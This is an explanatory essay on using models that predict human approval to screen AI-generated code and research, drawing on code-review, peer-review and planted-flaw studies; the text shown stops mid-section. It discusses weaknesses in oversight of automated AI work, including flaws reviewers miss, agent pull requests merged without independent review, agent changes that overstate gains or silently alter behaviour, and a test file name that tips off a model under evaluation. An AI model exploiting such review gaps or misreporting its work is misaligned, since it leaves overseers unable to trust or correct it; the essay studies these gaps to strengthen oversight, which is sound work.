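# Predicted human approval of technical work that humans cannot evaluate

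## The proposal to predict human approval, and the objection to it

Approval prediction is a method of checking technical work in which a machine-learning model estimates how likely a human reviewer would be to approve it. The piece of work, called an artifact, may be a change to a program, the design of an AI model or a recipe for training one, a mathematical proof, or an experiment with its conclusions. The method is attractive because a trained model can go through far more artifacts than people can read. The main objection is that the model learns the reviewers' errors along with their judgement, and so passes the same flaws they would.

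Suppose that a company's AI agents propose 5,000 changes to its software every day, and its engineers can carefully read only fifty of them. The company trains a model on several hundred thousand past reviews to estimate the probability that an engineer would approve each new change. Changes that score above 95% go straight into the product, and the rest wait for a person to review them.

Queues of this size exist. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for more than four fifths of the rise, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's automated reviewer has reached 25,000 changes a day. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that code output per engineer there tripled in a year, and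 that customers said reviewers skimmed many changes that needed a careful reading. Using AI for part of the review does not obviously clear the backlog. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up.

### How an approval predictor works

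Building a predictor starts with a record of past reviews, each pairing an artifact x with a verdict y, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output p(x), a number between 0 and 1, fits the verdicts as closely as possible, without taking into account whether the artifacts worked. The usual measure of fit is a penalty of −log p(x) for every approved artifact and −log(1 − p(x)) for every rejected one. The average penalty is lowest when p(x) equals the share of artifacts like x that reviewers approve, so p(x) estimates the probability of approval.

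Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) built a simple predictor of this kind in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers either merge or close. The team used AIDev, a collection of pull requests by people and AI agents, and counted a merge as acceptance and a closure without merging as rejection. As inputs, they used information a maintainer could see at submission, such as the length of the title and description, the number of lines and files changed, and the project's popularity. They excluded reviewers' comments and test results because these arrive later. They fitted five kinds of classifier and tested each on data not used to train it.

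The best of them, a random forest (a vote among 400 decision trees), reached an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted acceptances that were real, with recall, the share of real acceptances that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Because maintainers had merged almost 92% of the requests, accepting every request would score 0.957. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random merged request above a random rejected one, is more informative. It was 0.676, where guessing gives 0.5. The precision and recall imply that the forest identified about four of the roughly 82 rejected requests in every thousand. Description length and title length carried more weight in the model than most measures of the size of the change, and no input described what the code does. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using the model to help order the queue and advise against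 using it to decide which requests to merge.

A model that reads the code itself has more information to predict from. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) describes further training *CodeReviewer*, a language model for code, to predict whether a change needs a reviewer's comment. The training labels still record what reviewers did. In data on agent-written pull requests, a merge often reflects less than a considered human judgment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of such pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories had no recorded review and that other agents alone had reviewed a further 23%.

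The last component is the release rule. Given a threshold t, every artifact with p(x) of at least t is released, and people review the rest. Raising t gives reviewers more to read and reduces the number of artifacts released without human review. A team can also fix the amount of reading in advance and use the model's ranking to select what people read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a model that works this way, though it predicts effort rather than approval. The fifth of the queue that it ranked highest contained 69% of the requests that would take the most work.

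A verdict can be wrong in two ways, and the two errors matter differently. The table compares the verdict with ground truth, which is whether the artifact is actually sound, regardless of what any reviewer says. The invented counts show what the engineers in the example might have decided if they had read all 5,000 changes.

| | Artifact is sound | Artifact has a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | correct approval (4,600) | false approval (20) |
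| **Reviewer rejects** | false rejection (300) | correct rejection (80) |

A false approval is the approval of an artifact with a flaw serious enough to warrant rejection, and it leaves a flaw in place that can do damage. A false rejection wastes good work. The 20 false approvals here are a fifth of the flawed changes but only 0.4% of the approved ones, so an engineer who looks back over approved work will seldom come across one.

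### What Drexler proposed

The idea of using models of human approval in automated research is older than these queues, and it is prominent in the work of K. Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long technical report published at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI research is a collection of tasks that machines can take over one at a time. The result could be a set of separate services that together speed up the development of further services, whereas much earlier writing had imagined advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself. Some services would suggest implementations, and others would build and test systems or monitor them in use. People would set the goals. Another service would model human concerns, and this modelling is where predictions of approval would be used.

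Drexler wanted to train models to predict human approval from people's opinions about actions and their effects. He took the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that much of the written record describes what people did and what others thought of it. News, history, fiction, law, philosophy and advice columns would serve as training data, and the public could compete to find cases that the model gets wrong. The resulting models could provide "strong priors and common-sense constraints" on how AI services are built and how they act. A prior is a starting assumption that more specific evidence can overturn.

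Drexler listed several uses for an approval model. In engineering design, it would check that a proposal had the standard features people expect, and would reject options with predictable and excessive side effects. In biomedical research, it would direct scarce human attention to the plans most likely to worry people. If the model predicted concern but could not predict whether people would approve, the system should ask them. Drexler also wanted other AI systems to criticise and monitor plans. He thought approval models were needed mainly for applications that affect the world, and that safety required minimal human oversight of basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms, architectures and training methods.

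Drexler did not say that approval models could find technical flaws. He twice noted that predicting whether people would approve of an event differs from predicting the event. A research plan that involves kidnapping test subjects, an example he borrowed from the AI researcher Nate Soares, is easy for an approval model to judge because the objectionable part is in the plan. A drug that turns out to damage the liver is harder to judge if nobody foresaw the damage. Drexler accepted that approval models may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences but held that they could still judge the predicted and intended ones. Most technical flaws are consequences that nobody intended or foresaw. In his sketch of an automated design system, the main means of catching them is a separate loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results.

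Screening technical work by predicted approval therefore extends Drexler's proposal. It predicts reviewers' verdicts on code, proofs and experiments instead of opinions about conduct, and it uses the prediction to decide whether an artifact is good enough to use. The objection is to this extension and would leave most of Drexler's claims unaffected.

### The objection in five steps

A recent statement of the worry comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss AI agents that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. Much of that research, they argue, consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training agents on human feedback will not do for such tasks, because "human approval does not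 indicate correctness". They are writing about how to train the agents that do the work, but the reasoning carries over to a model that screens it. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The training signal of an approval predictor is reviewers' verdicts.
2. Reviewers miss some serious flaws.
3. A good predictor of their verdicts reproduces those misses.
4. Work beyond human ability contains more flaws of the kind that reviewers miss.
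5. So predicted approval cannot screen such work unaided.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it fails only if the labels come from somewhere other than reviewers, such as from what happened after release. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training signals, makes the same distinction, between evaluators that reuse human judgements and rewards taken from a model's own statistics, stored references or observable outcomes. Meta's RADAR relies on outcomes in one important respect, because its risk score estimates the chance of a production incident, a failure in the running service. RADAR passes a change only if fixed rules, the risk score and a language model's reading of the code all clear it. Human verdicts have only a minor role, as when an automated source of changes loses its eligibility because people reject too many of them. Adams and colleagues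 report that incidents followed RADAR-reviewed changes at a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, but RADAR takes low-risk changes by design, so one would expect a much lower rate even from a mediocre reviewer.

A second case shows that a substitute for human approval can behave very differently from a model that imitates it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now uses a classifier to decide on commands that users previously approved by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of these requests, so a model that accurately predicted their decisions would have allowed nearly all of them. Anthropic instead designed its classifier to catch irreversible, destructive and outward-reaching actions. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%.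 However, it only screens actions, and a safe command can still produce wrong code.

Premise 2 fails only if reviewers catch every flaw that matters, perhaps with the help of debate between AI systems or machine-written critiques. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, explains that raters who cannot follow a language model's answer may mark it down when it is correct, or give it a high mark when it is wrong but looks convincing. Expertise does not always help. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiment and then relativity led them to abandon it.

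Premise 3 depends on what "good" means. A predictor is scored on how often it agrees with reviewers, so "approve" counts as the right answer for the 20 flawed changes in the table that they would have approved. A model that flagged all 20 would lose 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The premise would be false if real predictors still disagreed with the reviewers where the reviewers are wrong. That could happen because the reviewers' misses are scattered and the model averages them out, or because the model has information the reviewers lack and some of it affects its output.

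The argument so far is not specific to advanced AI. On ordinary work, a predictor that inherits all its reviewers' misses is no worse than the reviewers, and it can read all 5,000 changes, while they can read only 50. That would benefit many companies. Under premise 4, however, the misses increase, and the reviewers' record on older work no longer indicates how many there are. Suppose the agents improve and still leave 100 serious flaws a day, but in places where the engineers would catch only 20 of them instead of 80. False approvals rise from 20 to 80 a day, and the approval rate rises too.

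Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect a shift in this direction. Agents make mistakes unlike human ones, and reviewers are not looking for them. In their example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is about. Some advanced work may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Reviewers also hurry when there is a lot of work to review, and training on human approval favours errors that look right. However, a system able to do superhuman work might also make far fewer serious errors. If it makes so few that even the hidden ones become rarer, premise 4 is false.

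The conclusion in step 5 applies only to a predictor that screens work *unaided*, so it doesn't rule out using one alongside tests, critics or a sample of careful human reviews. It also depends on false approvals being harmful, and is weaker where a missed flaw does little harm and is soon noticed. Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most fields later work reveals earlier mistakes. They make an exception for the judgement that an advanced AI system is safe to deploy, because a mistake there may be discovered only after the system has caused harm.

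## Approval and correctness as two different targets

The objection arises because the predictor estimates approval, while its users want to know whether the work is correct. Approval is a particular person's decision under particular conditions, whereas correctness is a property of the work itself, relative to its purpose. For example, a program that loses data will still do so after a tired engineer approves it.

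Let a(x, r, c) be reviewer r's verdict on artifact x under conditions c, with 1 for approval, and let s(x) be 1 if the artifact is sound. The predictor's output p(x) estimates the average of a(x, r, c) over the reviewers and conditions in the training record. Soundness does not depend on r or c, so a company that replaced its reviewers or doubled their workload, and then retrained the model, could change every p(x) without changing any s(x).

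Approval rates vary widely with the project reviewing the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make open-source software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The association remained after the team controlled for the agent, the size of the change and the kind of inefficiency it addressed. Maintainers also reject some requests for reasons unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) includes closures by maintainers who refuse on principle to review AI-generated code, and by others who thought that a change "looks AI to me".

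### Approved but wrong, sound but rejected

False approvals are easy to find among merged changes. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the software before and after each one. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three made the software faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did without saying so in their descriptions. One of these added a binary search, which requires sorted data, to a Java library. The search missed a key that had been inserted out of order, and the project later had to fix it. The team chose fixes that were easy to build and run, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

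*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examines 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The researchers used SonarQube, a tool that checks code for known kinds of mistakes without running it, to check each project before and after the merge. It flagged 48 new bugs, 41 of them at its highest severity. The most common was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, an objective error that can crash a Python program. Such tools raise false alarms, and the study didn't compare the agents' fixes with fixes by people.

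Sound work also gets rejected. Qi and colleagues managed to run 23 rejected fixes, and six worked as claimed, including one that cut a program's memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation. Thirteen did not, so the maintainers were often right to reject a fix, although they rarely asked for a measurement.

In other cases, the change does what its author reports, but the maintainer still doesn't want it. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, proposed postponing some slow imports in a project called Thoth until the first INIT command, and reported that this cut loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to wait for the imports, and closed the request.

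### Two questions in one verdict

A reviewer normally decides two things together, whether the maintainers want a change and whether it works. The Thoth maintainer was answering only the first question. The people who run a project have authority over that question because they decide what the project is for and will have to maintain whatever they accept. When they decline a feature, usually no further fact could show that they wanted it after all. Their authority has limits, though, because what they want depends partly on what they believe. The Thoth maintainer, for example, would have had a reason to reconsider if some sessions never ran INIT.

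Reviewers have only evidence about whether code works. Whether a binary search finds the key depends on the code and the data, so every maintainer of a project can agree that it does and be wrong.

A single yes or no records both answers. As a rough model,

P(approve x) = P(reviewer wants x) × P(reviewer believes x works, given that they want it).

The second factor is about a belief. Neither factor is the probability that x works.

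Whether a pull request is merged or rejected often seems to have little to do with faults in the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They found a technical failure in about 36%, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work, and a workflow reason in 31%, such as a duplicate or inactive request. They could find no reason for the remaining third. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analyzes 600 rejections and attributes 22% to faults in the code.

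A model could agree with reviewers nearly all the time without being able to detect bugs. Suppose maintainers reject 100 of 1,000 proposed code changes, 22 because of faults in the code and 78 for other reasons. A model that recognises all 78 but cannot tell working code from broken code would agree with the maintainers on 978 changes. Its AUC would be 0.89 (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5), because it would rank the 78 correctly and the 22 at chance. It would approve all 22 faulty changes that the maintainers caught, along with any that they missed.

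### What models of merging learn

Published models of merging leave out much the same information as this imaginary one. Pansuriya and colleagues built a random forest with no information about what the code does, and it barely improved on accepting every request. Their logistic regression, which they weighted to take rejections more seriously, found more of the rejected requests but also wrongly flagged many merged ones. Its precision and recall imply that, in every thousand requests, it flagged about 31 of the 82 that were rejected and 177 that were merged. The team found that the worst errors included requests with clear titles and small changes that reviewers had rejected because the code did the wrong thing, lacked tests or was hard to maintain. The inputs could not have revealed that the code did the wrong thing.

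In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) got a much closer fit on 40,214 pull requests from the same collection. Their logistic regressions used 64 features covering the size of the change, its description, the submitter, the project, linked issues and the review discussion. The models reached an AUC of 0.88 for requests by people and 0.96 for requests by agents. They then removed one family of features at a time and measured how much the fit worsened. By that measure, attributes of the submitter accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for people's requests and 76% for agents'.

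The attribute that stood out among those was whether the account that submitted the request also handled the merge. If so, the odds of merging were 219 times higher for people's requests and 5,419 times higher for agents'. This attribute is useless for forecasting because it is known only after the merge. The same account handled both steps in 78% of merged agent requests, which may mean that those requests had no independent review.

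The fit was much looser for Copilot (AUC 0.775) than for OpenAI's Codex (0.997). Self-merging may explain much of the difference. In Qi and colleagues' sample, the people operating Codex usually merged its pull requests themselves, whereas Copilot opened pull requests from its own account and somebody else had to merge them.

A model can match recorded merges closely without detecting a single bug. A merge may depend more on habit or project ownership than on review, and a record full of such merges contains little technical judgement to imitate. If engineers had read the code before deciding, a model would have to pick up some signs of faulty code to predict their rejections well. Researchers can test whether such a model has learned more about correctness than its approval score shows by asking it directly whether code is correct.

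### Verdicts with little judgement behind them

Even when someone has read the artifact, their verdict may reflect less judgement than it appears to. The evidence comes from preference labels, each recording which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use these labels to train reward models, then use the reward models' scores to help train another model or select among its outputs.

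In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people who produce such labels show choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched the option one chose. Fifty paid online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, a new page asked for reasons. It usually showed the chosen answer, but on four trials per person it showed the rejected one, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. In 42 trials, they drew their reasons from the answer they had rejected. One participant chose the better of two answers, then praised the accuracy of the other, which called Lucifer a planet.

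The computer stored each choice before the switch, so the 91% figure does not show that any labels were wrong. In 69 trials, people's reasons still fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had some basis for it. People also had to rely on memory to notice the switch, because the page showed only one answer. Still, the result undermines the idea that a fluent justification proves that someone thought the verdict through. It is unclear how far this applies to engineers. Wu tested people who were paid to judge unfamiliar text, and someone who will have to maintain the code may remember their reasons better.

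Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some labels record no real preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because they were asked, without having an opinion. In one dataset, the same annotator rated an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, which can shift with whatever is on their minds, and from ratings that come from misreading the task. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the shares do not describe labels in general, and they concede that people probably do have stable preferences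 where one answer is clearly better.

When reviewers are asked what they want, a non-attitude (an answer with no real opinion behind it) is a serious failure, because their authority on the question presumes that they want something. But whether code works doesn't depend on the reviewer having an opinion, and an engineer who approves a change to clear the queue just hasn't checked whether it works.

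### Approval as evidence of quality

A defender of approval prediction could accept all of this and still argue that approval and quality go together on ordinary work, which is all that screening needs. Some evidence supports this. According to *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), reviewers are mainly concerned with features and functional correctness, and security accounts for 5.6% of comments on rejected pull requests and 3.1% on accepted ones. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that merge rates vary with how agents write their descriptions, but they also saw maintainers merge poorly structured requests, and they consider code quality a central factor in the outcome.

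The most direct evidence comes from a blind comparison by Qi and colleagues. They gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes with every sign of the outcome removed. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. They asked the model which fix it would merge, and it picked the merged one in 33 pairs, citing readability, exaggerated claims and unnecessary complexity. Accepted fixes therefore differ from rejected ones in ways that can be seen in the fixes themselves, though the model's reasons were mostly about how well made a fix is and only partly about whether it works.

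How strongly approval indicates soundness depends on how often reviewers approve flawed work. In the example of 5,000 daily changes, the odds that a change is sound are 49 to 1 before review and 4,600 to 20, or 230 to 1, among approved changes. The engineers approve 94% of sound changes and 20% of flawed ones, so approval multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates, about 4.7. If the agents' flaws moved to places where people seldom look, and the engineers therefore approved 80% of flawed changes, approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.2, raising them to 57.5 to 1. Controlled tests with known bugs can measure the approval rate for flawed work, but it can't be calculated from the approvals alone.

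A predictor's correlation with quality can also depend on cues that stop varying. Description length, on which the forest of Pansuriya and colleagues relied heavily, may be one. In the sample of Qi and colleagues, rejected fixes had longer descriptions than merged ones, with a median of 271 words against 97, but the difference disappeared when the team looked at Copilot, Codex and Devin separately. Codex writes short descriptions and maintainers accept most of its fixes, while Copilot and Devin write long ones and maintainers accept a smaller share of their fixes. Length had mostly indicated which agent wrote the change. If one agent wrote all of a company's 5,000 daily changes, the company would learn nothing from description length, even if length had predicted approval well in a record of changes from several agents.

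## Flaws that competent reviewers miss

Premise 2 of the objection is that reviewers miss some serious flaws, and the faulty merges in open-source projects show that they do. To measure how often, researchers need work they already know is flawed, so they usually plant the flaws themselves.

How hard a flaw is to find depends on the reviewer, the time available and the tools. Here, a flaw counts as subtle for a reviewer if they have less than a 50% chance of noticing it with the time and tools they have. The cutoff is arbitrary, but with any cutoff the same flaw can be subtle in one review and not in another. For example, people easily see a function call with the wrong number of arguments in a ten-line change but easily overlook it in a two-thousand-line one. A tool such as SonarQube can find it in both.

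Reviewers miss flaws for three different reasons. A reviewer may be thinking about naming or structure and overlook evidence they would otherwise recognise. A reviewer may look straight at the evidence and not know that it is a problem. Or a reviewer may not understand the work well enough to tell what would count as a flaw in it. A reminder helps someone who was not looking, and a lesson helps someone who did not know, but neither does much for someone who cannot follow the work. Experimenters can therefore learn something about the cause of a miss by changing what they tell reviewers and counting the misses again.

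### Planted security flaws

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, run online with 146 people, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in the code. Both came from a failure to check what the user typed in, and the code on the screen was enough to find either one.

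Eighty people received a change that allowed SQL injection. The program pasted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type text that the database would run as an instruction. Textbooks use this attack as a standard example. The other 66 people received a change that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. This flaw is no harder to understand, but it has no famous example.

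Of the 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The paper's text has 18% for the unchecked number, which does not match the counts in its table. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found the SQL injection was about three times the share who found the unchecked number.

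The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its kind or location, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. Several of them said they had been checking for other things the first time, and one wrote of being "more inclined to look for code correctness".

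Of the sixty people who never found the flaw, 45 had reviewed the code with the unchecked number. When the researchers showed them what they had missed, those 45 most often cited a lapse of attention (ten mentions) or said they had focused on other aspects of the code (nine). Six mentions concerned a lack of knowledge or experience. In another eight, participants had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability and stopped looking. The researchers had planted that bug to check that people were making an effort. Finding it had no significant relationship with finding the vulnerability, so the misses do not seem to come only from people who were not trying.

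Since the same people looked twice, the warning's effect is hard to separate from that of extra time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review. The code change under review, a feature for registering users on a website, had two vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

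| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction made an enormous difference. A rough calculation separates looking from knowing. Suppose that everyone whom the researchers told to look for security flaws did so. Then 46% of people who look will recognise the password in the log, and

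P(found without instruction) = P(looks) × P(recognises, given that they look),

so P(looks) is about 0.03 / 0.46, or 7%. The same sum for MD5 gives 35%. These estimates are shaky, the first especially, because it rests on one person out of 33. They are also probably too high. People who think about security unprompted are likely to be better at recognising such flaws, in which case fewer of them must have been looking.

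More surprisingly, the checklists added no significant improvement. Even with the short checklist, which the researchers had tailored to the flaws in the change, more than half of the reviewers missed the password in the log. Some reviewers did not know that MD5 was unsafe. Others assumed that security was someone else's job. One of these, who had been given no security instructions, wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

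The earlier calculation of how much evidence approval provides assumed that engineers catch 80% of flawed changes. In both experiments, fewer than 80% of each group found a vulnerability on a first reading. If reviewers approve whatever they see no fault in, they would approve 35% of changes with the SQL injection, 79% of changes with the unchecked number and, without instructions, 97% of changes with the password in the log. If they still approved 94% of sound changes, approval would multiply the odds of soundness by about 2.7, 1.2 and 1.0 respectively, instead of 4.7. A factor of 1.0 means that an uninstructed reviewer's approval would be no evidence about whether a program leaks passwords into its logs. The experimenters recorded what people noticed, not whether they would have merged the change, so the real factors could differ.

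The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers who are responsible for the code might take more care, so it helps to look at reviews from a working project.

### Security flaws that passed review in Chromium OS

Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebooks, requires a review of every change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 of the project's reviews in which somebody spotted a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that turned out to contain one. Medical researchers call this a case-control design and use it to compare the histories of people with and without a disease.

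The two groups contained very different kinds of flaw. Reviewers had caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly. But they had missed 72 of 81 failures to check input, 58 of 66 faults in access control, and 62 of 65 cases where the program used something after it had expired or been released. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch what they can judge from a few lines of code and to miss what requires running the program or understanding a larger part of it.

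These shares depend on how the team gathered its two groups of flaws, so 72 of 81 (89%) is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate. The team found the caught flaws by searching review comments for 105 keywords, including "race", "leak" and the names of several dangerous functions, and it found the missed ones in the project's bug tracker. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has yet discovered. The differences between kinds of flaw are more informative than any single share, though the keywords may have exaggerated them by favouring flaws with a recognisable name.

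The team also fitted a statistical model to 12 attributes of the reviews. The odds that reviewers detected a flaw fell by about a quarter for each additional directory the change touched. More experienced reviewers were, unexpectedly, more likely to miss a flaw, perhaps because they receive harder changes or more changes than they can read well. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which counts against the hope that a second reviewer will catch what the first missed.

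These flaws only loosely fit the third way of missing something. A reviewer who has seen three of the forty files cannot work out how long an object will stay in memory, but could with another day and the rest of the code. In the notation above, d is low because t is small.

### Planted errors in research papers

Peer reviewers of research miss most errors of method, even though peer review is slower than code review and they know that looking for such errors is part of the job. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. They sent the papers to the reviewers one after another and trained some of the reviewers in between.

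Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Not everyone returned a review each time, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. The reviewers did not rush. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives average times of 117 minutes for those with training and about 109 minutes for those without.

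The error reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that could favour one treatment. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

A reviewer may reject a paper with nine major errors after finding only one of them, so the verdict can be right even when the review is poor. If papers have only one major error each, and reviewers find such an error 29% of the time, they will miss it in about seven papers out of ten, and the record of approvals will not distinguish those papers from sound ones. The real figure would depend on the error, since some are much easier to find than others.

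Training reviewers made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review with evidence up to April 2022, found only one trial that measured the effect of training on finding errors, apparently the *BMJ* one. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers, and Cochrane has low confidence even in that difference. The security experiments may have turned out differently because telling programmers to think about security directs their attention to something new, whereas medical reviewers are already looking for errors of method, and a short course cannot give them years of statistical experience.

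Other studies have found results similar to the *BMJ*'s. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who added eight errors to a paper and found that no reviewer spotted more than five. Readers of published work may do far worse. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial, though they were presumably not reading it to check for errors.

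### Model designs and data leakage

A patient reader can in principle trace what an ordinary program does line by line, but cannot do the same with a design for an AI model. The design specifies how many layers the model has, what data to train it on and how to adjust it, but the model's behaviour emerges from billions of numbers set during training. A reviewer can spot a slip in a formula or a choice that has failed before, but needs an experiment to learn whether a new training recipe beats the old one.

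*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research at an AI developer and halt work that nobody can explain. The auditors would require a thorough grasp of the architecture, the code and the process, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, because that would exceed what the industry understands.

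The reviewer of a model design mostly reviews the evidence for it, and in machine learning that evidence can be flawed even when the written account looks normal. Data leakage is the standard example. Researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another to see how it will do on cases it has not seen. Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or information that would not be available in real use, gets into training. The test score then overstates what the model can do.

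Suppose a team has 1,000 medical scans, five from each of 200 patients, and wants to train a model to recognise a disease. It sets aside a random 20% of the scans for testing. For more than 99.8% of the test scans, the model will have trained on another scan of the same patient, because the chance that all four of the patient's other scans are also in the test set is only about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model can therefore score well by identifying patients and memorising which of them had the disease. If it is right 95% of the time for patients in its training data and 70% of the time for new ones, the paper will report 95% accuracy, but a hospital that uses the model on new patients will get 70%.

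Reviewers can miss this flaw in any of these ways. Many will pass over "We held out 20% of the scans at random" because it describes normal practice. A reviewer who stops at it needs to know that patients appear more than once in the data and that this matters. If the paper doesn't report how many scans came from each patient, or doesn't describe the step that causes the leak, only someone who opens the data or the code can find it. Splitting the data by patient would fix the problem in a line or two of code.

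Leakage is common in published work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found reports of leakage in 17 of them, affecting roughly 300 papers. Their survey counts only leaks that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show what fraction are detected or how many remain.

Reviewers seldom open the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, including reviews by AI models. One scientist said of a problem raised by an AI model, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out", and added that, if the code was correct, the core data in the paper were wrong. In another case, checking the code confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage. These individual comments don't show how often the AI reviewers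 were right, but they suggest that many flaws in research are hard to find only for reviewers who have just the paper and a few hours to read it.

Reviewers can miss the same kind of flaw in the software that runs experiments. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example in which a team's program tries many training configurations, scores the resulting models and promotes the best one for others to use. When a run stops early, the program fills in its missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an interrupted run can rank first partly because of scores on tests that were never run. The team lead believes that interrupted runs drop out of the ranking. Somebody had reviewed every pull request, and all the automated checks had passed.

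### Review of AI-written code

In the planted-flaw experiments, people reviewed one change or one paper, with as much time as they wanted. Reviewers now face far more code. Bodkin and colleagues measured how review changed in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with the nine months to June 2026. Over the whole period, the median amount of code that a regular contributor submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

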